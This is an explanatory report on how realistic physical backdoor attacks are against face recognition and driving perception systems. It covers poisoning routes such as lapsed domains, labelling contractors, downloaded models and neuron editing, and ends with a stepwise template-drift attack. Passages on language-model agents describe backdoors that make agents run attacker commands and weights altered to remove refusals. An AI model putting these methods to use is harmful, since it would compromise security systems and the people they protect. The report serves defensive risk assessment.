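# How realistic physical backdoor attacks are against deployed perception systems

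## What a physical backdoor attack is and what it needs to succeed

A physical backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a computer vision model during training. The trigger is a real object in front of the camera, which can be as ordinary as a sticker or a pair of sunglasses. Without the object, the model works normally, so routine testing finds nothing unusual. When the object appears, the model gives a wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. For example, a face recognition system might take a stranger for an employee, or a car's camera software might take a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2017, mostly on single models under laboratory conditions. Specialists disagree about how far the results apply to the face recognition, surveillance and driving systems in daily use.

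### How a few false examples plant a rule

A vision model is a mathematical function that takes in the pixel values of an image and returns a result, such as a probability for each of several kinds of traffic sign. The result also depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In supervised learning, the usual method, developers collect and label images, then run an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are as close as possible to the labels. They then test the model on labelled images kept out of training, and accept it if it gets enough of them right.

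This procedure has no way of telling a true regularity from a planted one. Suppose that some of the training images show stop signs with a yellow square on them, all under the label "speed limit". The algorithm can then bring the outputs closer to the labels by making a yellow square count towards "speed limit". Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the training problem as a sum of two parts:

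$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i} l(\theta, x_i, y_i) \; + \; \sum_{j} l(\theta, x'_j, y_t)$$

θ stands for the weights and *l* for the loss, the distance between an output and a label. The first sum runs over the clean images with their correct labels, and the second runs over the poisoned images, which all carry the attacker's target label *y*ₜ. The yellow square rarely appears in the clean images, so one set of weights can make both sums small. A backdoored model can therefore keep its normal accuracy.

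The traffic-sign example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the first demonstration of a backdoor of this kind. The researchers used 8,612 images of American stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They digitally added a trigger about the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) to some of the signs and changed those signs' labels to the ones the attack was meant to produce. Each of the three models trained this way classified more than 90 percent of the stop signs bearing its trigger as speed-limit signs. The models' average accuracy on unaltered signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a model trained without the altered images. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. This physical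 test covered only one sign in one photograph, and no car was acting on the model's output.

Gu and colleagues also found groups of neurons in the network that became active only when the trigger was in the image. The backdoor still had some effect after they retrained the model's last layers to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained model scored 74.9 percent on clean signs and 61.6 percent on signs with the trigger, while the same trigger lowered the score of a model without the backdoor by only 2.5 points.

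Their attacker fully controls the training, like a dishonest company to which the victim has outsourced the work. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, an insider who knows nothing about the model or the rest of the training data and can only slip in a few images. To a dataset of about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people, they added 57 pictures of faces with the trigger, a pair of purple sunglasses, drawn on, all labeled as one target person. The model then identified about 90 percent of test faces in those sunglasses as the target, while its accuracy on ordinary faces barely changed.

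The 57 added pictures were only about one in ten thousand of the dataset's 600,000, but they made up roughly a tenth of the pictures under a typical target's name, because the dataset held fewer than 500 pictures per person on average.

The same researchers also tested real glasses. Five people each posed at five angles in sunglasses and again in reading glasses, giving 50 photographs. Once the training set held 40 poisoned images, the model identified two of the five people as the target in every sunglasses photograph. For the other three, the attack failed on some photographs even with 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses worked less well, but once there were 80 poisoned images, the attack succeeded in at least one of each person's five photographs. Chen and colleagues call this a severe threat because an attacker needs only one angle that works. That is fair for a door that allows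 repeated attempts. The success rates are very rough, though, because there were only five photographs per person for each pair of glasses.

### Triggers, labels and rates

The trigger is the object or pattern that sets the backdoor off. A digital trigger is a change to the image file, so the attacker needs access to the image between the camera and the model. Wenger and colleagues consider that a strong assumption, and *CIS-BA* (2025), a study of backdoors in object detectors, also treats the need for image editing as a limit on real-world use. A physical trigger is part of the scene, and the attacker wears it or sticks it on something. This distinction applies only to the moment of attack, so the poisoned training images for a physical attack may still contain pasted-in triggers, as most of those in the two 2017 studies did.

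Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has added or altered. Dirty-label poisoning uses wrong labels, as with the stop signs marked "speed limit", while clean-label poisoning leaves every label looking correct, for example by putting the trigger only on pictures that really do show the target person. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the American standards agency NIST (2025) judges clean-label attacks more realistic because attackers often do not control the labelling, but adds that they typically need more poisoned examples.

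Studies mostly report the attack success rate, which *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the probability that a model gives the attacker's chosen output for an input containing the trigger. This rate describes one model that has already been poisoned.

An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker computes to fool a normally trained model, without access to its training. The attacker has to use whatever pattern the computation produces. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can choose an inconspicuous trigger but must first get access to the training data or the model.

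### From one model to a complete system

Perception in a door lock or a car relies on several components, not a single classifier. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), describe a face recognition system as a chain. A detector finds the faces in a picture and marks landmarks such as the eyes. An alignment step crops each face and rotates it to put the eyes in standard positions. Antispoofing checks that the face is live and not a photograph, a screen or a mask. An extraction model then converts the face into a numerical description, 512 numbers long in the systems they tested. The matcher compares this description with those in a database, made from each person's reference face at enrolment, and declares a match if the distance is small enough.

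The model in the glasses experiment was a closed-set classifier, which chose among people whose pictures it had trained on, so the attacker could label the poisoned images with the target's name. Modern systems do open-set face recognition. They compare people who were not in the training data, so an attacker cannot label poisoned images with an employee's name. In the main scenario that Le Roux and colleagues study, an accomplice therefore enrols while wearing the trigger, and others who wear the same trigger later match the accomplice. This attack requires an insider at enrolment as well as a poisoned model. Le Roux and colleagues fault most earlier research for using closed-set classifiers and for testing components in isolation.

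*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides a driving system into perception, planning and control stages, with perception using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Detection finds road users, signs and lane lines in the sensor data. Tracking links detections from successive frames into trajectories, so it tolerates an occasional false or missing detection, according to *SoK* (2022), a survey of AI security in autonomous driving. Fusion combines the results from different sensors. Planning picks a path, and control steers and brakes to follow it.

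To affect the driving, an error in the camera model has to last over many frames, get past the other sensors and change the planned path. How much the other sensors help depends on the target. Lidar can detect a pedestrian that the camera model missed, but it is little help in reading a sign. *AD²* (2026) examines newer end-to-end driving models, which couple perception and decision-making and pass internal numerical features between their parts. In these models, a disturbance at the camera can affect the driving disproportionately, and assessors have fewer places to check what went wrong.

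### Five conditions for a working attack

For an attack on a system in real use, five things have to hold together.

1. The attacker can reach the data or the model. This may mean contributing training images, working inside the company, or supplying a model that the victim builds on.
2. The poison survives data preparation. Developers may filter, crop and relabel images before training. NIST notes that data cleaning catches large amounts of poison better than small amounts, so an attacker has to trade strength against the risk of discovery.
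3. The model learns the rule. This is not automatic. In a version of the glasses experiment with fainter glasses in the poisoned images, Chen and colleagues got above 90 percent success from 57 images with purple sunglasses and 7.25 percent from 57 images with large black-framed glasses.
4. The trigger works in the complete system, in front of a real camera. *DETOUR* (2026), another study of object detectors, lists lighting, printing, materials and partial obstruction among the things that can weaken a trigger or make it fail, and objects also change in size and angle as the camera moves.
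5. The attacker has no better option. A backdoor is demanding: by NIST's account, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the input at the time of use. An adversarial patch, a printed photograph or a borrowed badge may do the job for less.

An attack success rate of 95 percent measures how well the model learned the rule and, if the test used real objects, how reliably the trigger works in the physical world. It doesn't measure whether the attacker can get poisoned images into the training set. If only one attacker in a hundred could do that, the 95 percent would apply only to that attacker.

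An attack must also get through every stage inside the system. For a complete face recognition system, Le Roux and colleagues compute a survival rate, the share of attack attempts that do so. They multiply the share of faces that the detector finds, the share of those that pass antispoofing, and the share of the remaining pairs that falsely match. When they put the backdoor in the extraction model and used a small patch as the trigger, only about a fifth of the faces reached that model, so even a perfect backdoor there could not have raised the survival rate above that. Other triggers did far better, and they conclude that one backdoored model is enough to compromise a whole system.

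In driving research, the gap can be even wider. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative earlier attacks on object detectors in a closed loop, where the car's reactions change what its cameras see next. None of them caused a collision or a traffic violation. The attacked models had no backdoors, and attacks redesigned for the whole vehicle did significantly better. Good perception scores don't guarantee safe driving either. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) constructed perception outputs that scored very highly on the standard quality measures but still made planners fail in a driving simulator.

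### Two views of the danger

Wenger and colleagues argue that physical backdoors "pose a serious real-world threat". The attacker in their face recognition experiments uses everyday objects as triggers and needs neither access to the camera software nor a custom-made pattern. The leading defences they tested largely failed to detect the poisoned data. They argue that if an attack is easy to trigger and hard to detect, defenders should not wait for it to happen.

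In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who build AI systems in industry and concluded that research is "often too generous with the attacker". They argue that academic studies tend to give attackers more access than outsiders usually get, and that researchers study models in isolation while companies use them inside larger systems. Still, every type of attack they examined, including backdoors, rests on assumptions that some real systems meet.

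The two positions conflict less than their wording suggests, because they concern different conditions. Wenger and colleagues assume an attacker can already insert mislabelled photographs into the training set, and they measure the effects. In their main experiments, the attacker can do this for every person in the set. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners whether a third party could access their training data at all.

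## Finding out who can alter the training data or supply the model

Most developers say that outsiders cannot access their training data. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners about one project each. In that survey, 71.6 percent said third parties had no access to the training data, and 6.6 percent said the data was open to them. The rest either said access was controlled or skipped the question.

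A backdoor attacker also has to show the trigger to the finished model. Only 4.7 percent of the participants, about 13 people, allowed outsiders access to both the training data and the live inputs. That figure is probably too low for cameras, because anyone can stand in front of a camera over a shop door, even if its developer would report that outsiders have no access to the inputs. For such a system, the 6.6 percent figure is more relevant.

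Their complaint that researchers assume attackers have too much access rests partly on an earlier review of 32 backdoor papers. In 20 of these, the attacker altered 10 to 30 percent of the training data, and in the other 12 less than 10 percent. Grosse and colleagues compared these figures with the share of training data that their participants took from public sources such as the internet. About 30 percent of participants took none, 20.4 percent took less than a tenth, and fewer than 10.7 percent fell into the 10-to-30 percent range that most of the papers study. These shares are upper limits on what one outsider could alter, because no single outsider controls all the public images that a company downloads.

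Even if outsiders cannot reach a developer's training data, they could have altered public examples before the developer collected them. Among the participants who reported that outsiders could not reach their training data, 47.1 percent used no public data, but about 42 percent took at least 1 percent of their data from public sources, including 17.4 percent who took more than half.

Pretrained models are the biggest opportunity for attackers in the survey. Almost half of the participants (48.1 percent) fine-tuned a third-party model, meaning they trained it further on their own data. Only 24.3 percent used no third-party models. An attacker who supplies the original model does not need access to the company's data.

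These findings are a rough guide to perception systems. The researchers found volunteers through personal contacts, social media and online AI communities, and 70 of the participants left some questions unanswered. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points, which accounts for chance but not for differences between volunteers and other developers. Only 9.2 percent, about 25 people, worked for carmakers or their suppliers. The survey also covered work outside vision. More than half of the participants worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 values, while even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. Most importantly, the access questions were about third parties, so the answers provide little evidence about access by employees or intruders.

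### Six routes into a model

A fuller check has to cover everyone who handles the images, labels or weights. The same six routes exist for any perception model, although their importance varies by industry.

| Route | What the attacker controls | How much is within reach | Trace left | What closes or narrows the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images scraped from the web | Images; labels too if the developer takes them from text on the same page | Usually well under 1% of a large dataset | Changed files, new domain owners | Keeping a fixed copy; checking files against the originals |
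| Data contributed by users | Images, and often labels | Depends on upload limits and on how many accounts one person can open | Account and upload records | Limits per contributor; a delay for review; independent labelling |
| Labelling contractors | Labels | One worker's batches, or everything a contractor handles | Disagreements between labellers; records of who labelled what | A second, independent labelling; test pictures with known answers |
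| Downloaded pretrained models | Weights | The whole model, before fine-tuning | The file and the uploader's account | Using the original developer's file; comparing weights; training from scratch |
| Compromised software or accounts | Possibly images, labels and weights | Whatever the stolen account can change | Login and change logs, unless the intruder removes them | Narrow permissions; file records that the same account cannot edit |
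| Staff | Images, labels or weights, depending on the job | Whatever the job allows | Logs that show only permitted access | Approval by a second person; separate control of data and release |

An attacker who controls only the labels is limited because the trigger must already be in the pictures. This matters little if the trigger is a common object. A dishonest labeller who wants to use sunglasses, for example, only has to wait for pictures of people wearing them. An attacker who controls only the images has to work with the existing labels, but may be able to choose which pictures to replace.

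### Buying the domains behind a published dataset

Maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses, each with a label or caption, because of copyright, privacy and storage costs. Each user then downloads the pictures separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an outsider can exploit this. When a website owner stops paying for a domain name and it lapses, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. The next person who downloads the dataset gets the new picture with the old label.

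The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in 2022 and checked which expired ones were for sale. At 2023 prices, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of any one of the datasets for no more than $60 a year. Three of the ten were face datasets, in which each picture is labeled with one person's name, usually a celebrity's. These three were the oldest and had the largest shares of pictures on expired domains.

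| Face dataset | Pictures | On lapsed domains | Available for $1,000 | Hashes published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% (about 4,400 pictures) | No |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% (about 600) | Yes |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% (about 190) | Yes, from version 1.2 |

These shares are large compared with the one picture in ten thousand that Chen and colleagues needed for their sunglasses backdoor, but all of those pictures were labeled with one target's name. An attacker who buys lapsed websites gets pictures of whoever those sites showed, so there may be many pictures of one person and none of another.

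The attacker can't edit the labels, because they are part of the published list. To test whether this prevents an attack, Carlini and colleagues used LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned web images. In their own copy, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions suited the attack (0.00025 percent of the dataset) and trained a model on the result. In 60 percent of attempts, the attack made the model assign a particular picture to the wrong class. Fixed labels are therefore a weak safeguard. However, the attack involved no trigger object, so it is only indirect evidence about physical backdoors.

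Buying a lapsed domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards, so a company still using a copy from before the domain lapsed is not exposed to this attack. But new downloads were common enough to matter. The researchers monitored lapsed domains they had bought and counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. People were downloading FaceScrub at least seven times a month and VGG Face at least three times.

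Carlini and colleagues also searched for signs that someone had already done this. They looked in the datasets LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found no attack. The one suspicious domain belonged to a domain trader whose site returned an advertisement for every image request.

A cryptographic hash can close this route. It is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file gives a different code. The maintainer publishes the hash of each original picture, and the user's software discards every picture that doesn't match. A picture that was already poisoned when the maintainer collected it would still pass.

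Hash checking also discards usable data, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Hashes also help only if someone checks them. For FaceScrub and PubFig, the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify the hashes. After the researchers' warning, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended checks, and the researchers added a checking option to the most widely used download tool. Three newer datasets, published after the first version of the paper, came without hashes.

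### People who contribute and label images

Some developers train on pictures that users upload or volunteers add to a shared collection. The contributor controls the picture and often its label, which allows dirty-label poisoning. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, which covers research on AI agents, describes a similar route, in which an attacker adds poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust.

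Moderators may remove bad contributions too late to keep them out of training data. Carlini and colleagues studied this problem on Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots that many developers train on. They estimated that someone who timed edits just before a snapshot could have got changes into the saved copies of 6.5 percent of English articles before volunteers reverted them. They doubt that anyone would reach that rate in practice, because Wikipedia limits the number of edits and bans vandals.

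They suggest delaying new material before it enters the snapshot. Wikipedia's editors revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90 percent within a day, so a one-day delay would keep most of them out. A developer could hold back uploaded pictures in the same way, but this helps only if reviewers can recognise the poisoned ones. A reviewer who doesn't know the person in a picture can't tell that a face in sunglasses has been labelled with the wrong name.

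Labelling contractors have access similar to that of staff, although they are formally outsiders. INSS (2026), in a memorandum on data poisoning, groups crowdsourced labelling with manipulation by insiders. A single worker usually sees only a few batches, while a manager at the contractor may be able to change all of them. Wrong labels are easier to catch than altered pictures, because a second person can label the same pictures independently and expose disagreements. This check is weaker if both labellers work for the same firm. A record of who labelled each picture helps trace wrong labels to their source.

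When models replace people in labelling training images, the risk of tampering shifts from the annotators to whoever supplies the labelling model. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes a related case in language models, where a "teacher" model working in a compromised setting generates poisoned training examples for another model. In vision, a labelling model with a backdoor could mislabel every picture that contains the trigger. Running the same model again to check its labels would reproduce the errors.

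### Downloaded models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tampering in a downloaded model. An attacker can hide malicious code in the model's files that runs when someone loads the model. Malware scanners are the usual defence. The attacker can also plant a backdoor by poisoning the weights, which contain no code for a scanner to find. Ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor too.

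Whoever trains the model chooses all of its training data and can poison as much of it as the attack needs. Later training on clean data does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign backdoor still had some effect after retraining on Swedish signs, and Zhang found a much stronger effect in language models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). Zhang poisoned 0.1 percent of the text used in the first stage of training, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command about 92 percent of the time when the trigger appeared.

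Unofficial copies deserve particular suspicion. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reported that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, had "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone had altered a language model's weights to stop it refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and users have downloaded some of them millions of times. All of them differ from the originals, so a difference in the weights alone does not reveal a backdoor. The same is true of a vision model that a stranger has fine-tuned.

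The basic precaution is to get the model from its original developer, check the file's hash and keep a copy for later comparison. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, points out that signatures, hashes and records of a model's origins improve transparency but don't establish that the model behaves safely. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the supplier released, and the supplier may be dishonest or may have unknowingly trained on poisoned web images. Training from scratch removes the dependence on a supplier, but it is expensive and makes the company's own data matter more.

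### Software, accounts and staff

Someone who breaks into a developer's systems may be able to change images, labels and weights. An attacker can get in through open-source code, because a malicious update can steal the passwords and access keys of everyone who installs it. Almost nine in ten participants in the survey by Grosse and colleagues used open-source code in their projects.

Attackers can also target the platforms where companies train and store models. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes IBM security research on such attacks, including stealing models from Amazon SageMaker and poisoning models on SageMaker and Microsoft's Azure ML. The research used poisoned models to run the attacker's code. Planting a backdoor is a different aim, but it requires much the same access, which is permission to change a stored model.

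With that permission, an attacker may not need any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that researchers planted a backdoor in an AI agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. They chose neurons that rarely become active and did no retraining, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). An intruder could make such edits through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so models a company trains itself are exposed as well as those it downloads.

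Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique, and the demonstration involved agents that run commands, not vision models. AI agents could find the edits when the researchers asked them to look, but a company needs the original weights to detect the edits reliably. Fine-tuning normally changes weights throughout a model, while these edits make large changes in a few places.

Logs of logins and file changes are the main evidence of a break-in, but a careful intruder leaves little to notice. Microsoft has described malware in a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner, that stole data, deleted its temporary files and then ran the normal scan, so the operators saw the result they expected. Digital signatures can also mislead, because they show which credentials were used but not who used them. In June 2026, attackers hijacked publishing credentials and used them to release malicious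 software packages with integrity signatures, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*.

An engineer who prepares the training set already has access to it and can change images and labels during normal work. Banerjee, writing for the policy institute IAPS, notes that poisoned examples can compromise a model without leaving obvious traces in it. The training set is then the best evidence, and a developer who overwrites it after each training run loses the chance to investigate.

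Companies can make such changes harder by requiring a second person to approve them and by storing a hash of every dataset version where the data team cannot edit it. These measures also limit an intruder with one stolen account. They will not prevent tampering if two employees work together, or if the approver checks only a sample of the pictures and misses the few poisoned ones.

### Whether access became easier in 2026

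Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* (12 November 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker running code on a victim's machine. They were writing about coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software.

Developers of vision models, like developers of coding agents, download datasets and checkpoints, so attackers can plant backdoors in both in a similar way. A backdoored coding agent can give an attacker control of a computer from anywhere in the world, while a physical backdoor in a camera system is useful only when someone brings the trigger to the camera. Criminals who find it worthwhile to backdoor a coding agent may therefore have no use for a physical backdoor.

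Thefts of developers' credentials are more directly relevant, because the same credentials may give access to a training pipeline. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents stole cloud and software-build credentials in November 2026, as soon as Python started. In *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, Kurmi (2026) reported that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in June because of one compromised contributor account. The attackers had planted files that ran when a developer opened the code in an AI coding tool or a common editor. AI coding tools have thus given intruders another way into model developers' machines. Both attacks targeted credentials, and a thief would still have had to find a training set or a stored model and know what to change.

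Malicious model files, by contrast, seem to be rare. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. The main campaign used language-model files to hide a program that controls Windows computers remotely. The scan checked the files for malicious content, so it doesn't measure how many models have poisoned weights.

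These cases don't measure a trend, and none involves a vision model. They suggest that access has become easier for intruders, who have more software and AI tools to exploit and may need to edit only a few neurons once inside. There is little sign of change since 2023 for outsiders who can only supply pictures, and the lapsed-domain attack has become harder where developers check the hashes. When assessing a particular system, it is therefore worth spending more time on who can change the stored data and weights than on whether the training set is public.

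## Who could poison face recognition and surveillance systems

A face recognition system depends on two collections of faces. The vendor or its suppliers build the models from training data, which consists mostly of strangers' pictures. The operator fills and manages the enrolment database, which holds reference faces of the people the system should recognise. An attacker needs access to the training data or the models to plant a physical backdoor, but many people with a reason to fool a particular door or camera could get access to the enrolment database much more easily.

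### How face pictures reach a vendor

*Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (Unnervik, 2024) describes a typical supply chain for face recognition models. One institution crawls websites for face pictures, labels them automatically with an existing face recognition model and publishes the dataset. Another downloads the dataset, trains a model on it and publishes the model. A third downloads the model, runs some performance tests and puts it into use. The dataset and model also pass through companies that store files or rent out computing power.

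Pictures from the web are often labeled with the wrong name, so developers clean the data. Le Roux and colleagues trained their extraction models on MS1MV2, a cleaned version of a large celebrity collection. The makers of MS1MV2 removed pictures whose numerical descriptions were too far from the others under the same name. This kind of cleaning should catch many strangers' faces labeled with a target's name. It is less likely to catch clean-label poison, because the face and the name match.

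The other models in the chain need different data. Face detectors learn from crowd scenes with a box around each face, and antispoofing models learn from live faces mixed with photographs and screens. Le Roux and colleagues used public datasets for both, but they note that the best antispoofing data in the industry is private. An outsider who can only put pictures on the web therefore has a better chance of poisoning the detector or the extraction model than the antispoofing model.

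### Why an accomplice has to enrol

*Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (Voth, Dane and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that Le Roux and colleagues built on. The poison trains the extraction model to give almost the same numerical description to every face that wears the trigger.

A stranger wearing the trigger still cannot open a door, because the employees enrolled without it and the stranger matches none of their descriptions. The attack therefore needs an accomplice who enrols with the trigger on. Anyone who wears it later gets the accomplice's access rights.

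Researchers have tried to design attacks that don't need the accomplice. In a one-to-one backdoor, the model mistakes a particular impostor wearing the trigger for a particular victim. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) points out that the attacker has to choose the impostor, the victim and the trigger before training. Unnervik planted such backdoors in open-set models trained on pictures of 10,575 people and reports success rates above 80 percent, but both the impostor and the victim were among those people. An attacker who wanted to pass as an ordinary employee would first have to get that employee's pictures into the vendor's training set.

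*A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) describes a more ambitious attack, in which a trigger lets the wearer pass as anyone in the database, including people who enrol later. When Le Roux and colleagues tried this kind of attack on current extraction models, the success rate never exceeded 15.2 percent, and the highest rates came from the models that had trained least well. That rate is for each pair of faces compared. It is poor for an attacker trying to unlock a phone that stores one face, but a door that compares each visitor with hundreds of stored faces gives the attacker many more chances of a match.

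The need for an accomplice rules out most outsiders. Someone who poisons web pictures must find out which buildings use the model trained on them and recruit a person who can enrol at one of those buildings. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024), a study of adversarial masks worn at enrolment, suggests that an insider might help because attackers have compromised them or because they are selling access. The same insider could often lend a badge or hold a door open instead, so a shared trigger is more useful when several people need to get in over a long period.

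Operators can make enrolment harder to abuse by having a guard supervise it and refuse stickers, masks and dark glasses. Automatic picture-quality checks are a weaker barrier, since most of the triggers Le Roux and colleagues used appeared acceptable in a preliminary test of one such check. Enrolment at home through an app is the weakest arrangement, because nobody sees what the person is wearing.

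### Judging the candidates

| Candidate | Access | Skill | Likely motive | Easier option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor staff | Images, labels or weights | Usually sufficient | Money, coercion or a grievance | Stealing data; hiding an override in ordinary software |
| Labelling or hosting contractors | Labels, or stored images and weights | Low for labels, high for weights | A bribe | Selling the face data |
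| Supplier of one model | The whole of that model | Sufficient | Weak, unless someone pays or compels it | Misusing maintenance access |
| State acting through a supplier | Whatever the supplier has | High | Getting agents past checks | Genuine papers in a false name; changing a database |
| People whose photographs are scraped | Their own pictures | Low with a ready-made tool, high for a backdoor | Privacy | Taking pictures offline; covering the face |

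Vendor staff are the best placed to poison these systems. According to Le Roux and colleagues, the earlier attack on modern extraction models required control of the training procedure as well as the data. They showed that poisoned data alone is enough, so an engineer who prepares pictures but never touches the training code could also carry out the attack. The engineer would still need someone to enrol at the right customer's site, since a vendor may sell the same model to hundreds of customers.

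Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, assume an attacker of this kind, with write access to the training data. In their defence, five models that interpret both pictures and text look for possible triggers in each picture and decide by majority vote. They report that it found and corrected every poisoned image in tests on three datasets. A vendor would need someone who did not prepare the data to run such a check on the final copy, since an insider could otherwise add the poison afterwards. Real collections also contain many innocent hats and glasses, and reviewers may start to ignore a check that keeps flagging them.

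Backdoors in antispoofing systems are unusually simple for labelling contractors to plant. Le Roux and colleagues planted one by adding a trigger to pictures of fake faces and changing the label from "spoof" to "live". If the trigger is a common pair of glasses, a dishonest labeller only has to label fake faces wearing them as "live". But the researchers poisoned a tenth of the data, more than one labeller on a large project would normally handle. A hosting company has access to far more of the data, but planting a backdoor would put its whole business at risk, so an intruder using its systems is a more likely attacker than the company.

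The supplier of an antispoofing model may not need an accomplice. Le Roux and colleagues' backdoored antispoofing models accepted up to 100 percent of fake faces that carried a trigger. An attacker could therefore hold up a printed photograph of an employee with the trigger on it, and the normal extraction model could then recognise the employee. This is an inference from their results, because in their tests of complete systems both of the compared faces carried the trigger. It suggests that buyers should examine the supplier of the antispoofing model as carefully as the supplier of the face matcher.

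Commercial suppliers have little to gain from planting backdoors in their models and could lose many customers. In 2024, Unnervik knew of no case of backdoored weights being found in real use. The motive is stronger if a state can pay or compel the supplier, because intelligence services have a lasting interest in getting people past cameras and border controls.

A state may also want a face recognition system to miss an agent whose photograph is on a watchlist. Le Roux and colleagues did not test this, but their attack should have that effect, because the trigger moves the wearer's numerical description away from the one made from the watchlist photograph. The agent would not need an accomplice. The agent could instead wear a cap and a face mask, which cost almost nothing but may draw attention at an airport.

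An agent who is not on any watchlist can travel on a genuine passport issued in a false name, and the face will match the document. Human checks matter too. Unnervik contrasts a border system that decides alone with one that advises an officer, who may notice that a traveller looks nothing like the person the system has named.

People whose photographs are scraped control very little of a dataset, but perhaps enough for a clean-label attack. *Wicked Oddities* studies an attacker who supplies pictures of only one class, such as one person's face, and knows nothing about the model or the other classes. Choosing carefully which of those pictures to poison made the attack more effective. A person could do something similar by posting many pictures of themselves wearing a trigger. It is hard to see what they would gain, though, since at most other people wearing the trigger would look like them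 to the system. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting the number of pictures per person, as Le Roux and colleagues recommend.

### The enrolment database as an easier target

Someone who can edit the enrolment database can add an attacker's face under an employee's name, replace an existing reference or give an enrolled visitor more access rights. If the site uses a watchlist, they can also delete an entry from it. None of this requires machine learning skills, a trigger or contact with the vendor. Receptionists, security staff, administrators and the company that maintains the access software could all make these changes, as could anyone who steals one of their passwords.

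However, the attack leaves lasting evidence in the database. If the system stores photographs, a colleague can see that the face doesn't match the name. To protect privacy, some systems keep only a numerical description of the face, and a person cannot tell from 512 numbers whose face it is. Operators of those systems depend more on logs, a second person's approval for each enrolment, and periodic re-enrolment.

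An attacker can also corrupt a reference without editing the database, by changing what the camera sees during enrolment. In a survey of earlier attacks, Unnervik lists one that projected stripes of light onto faces and poisoned only the enrolment stage, not the training data. Its success rate ranged from 16 to 88 percent.

A backdoor is a roundabout way to get into a single building, because the attacker has to poison a model and also arrange a dishonest enrolment, when the enrolment alone could be enough. A backdoor makes more sense where reviewers check the database carefully, because the accomplice's entry shows the right face under the right name, and its most unusual feature is a pair of glasses.

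### Face templates that update themselves

Faces change with age, beards and glasses, so some systems add newly accepted pictures to a user's stored reference, or template. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, showed how an attacker can exploit these updates using only the camera:

1. The attacker obtains a photograph of the victim and uses a face recognition model to compare it with the attacker's own face.
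2. The attacker works out a series of intermediate appearances between the two faces.
3. The attacker presents the appearance closest to the victim. The system accepts it as the victim and adds it to the template.
4. The template now covers a slightly wider range of faces, so the system also accepts the next appearance, which is a little more like the attacker.
5. After several rounds, the system accepts the attacker's own face and continues to accept the victim's.

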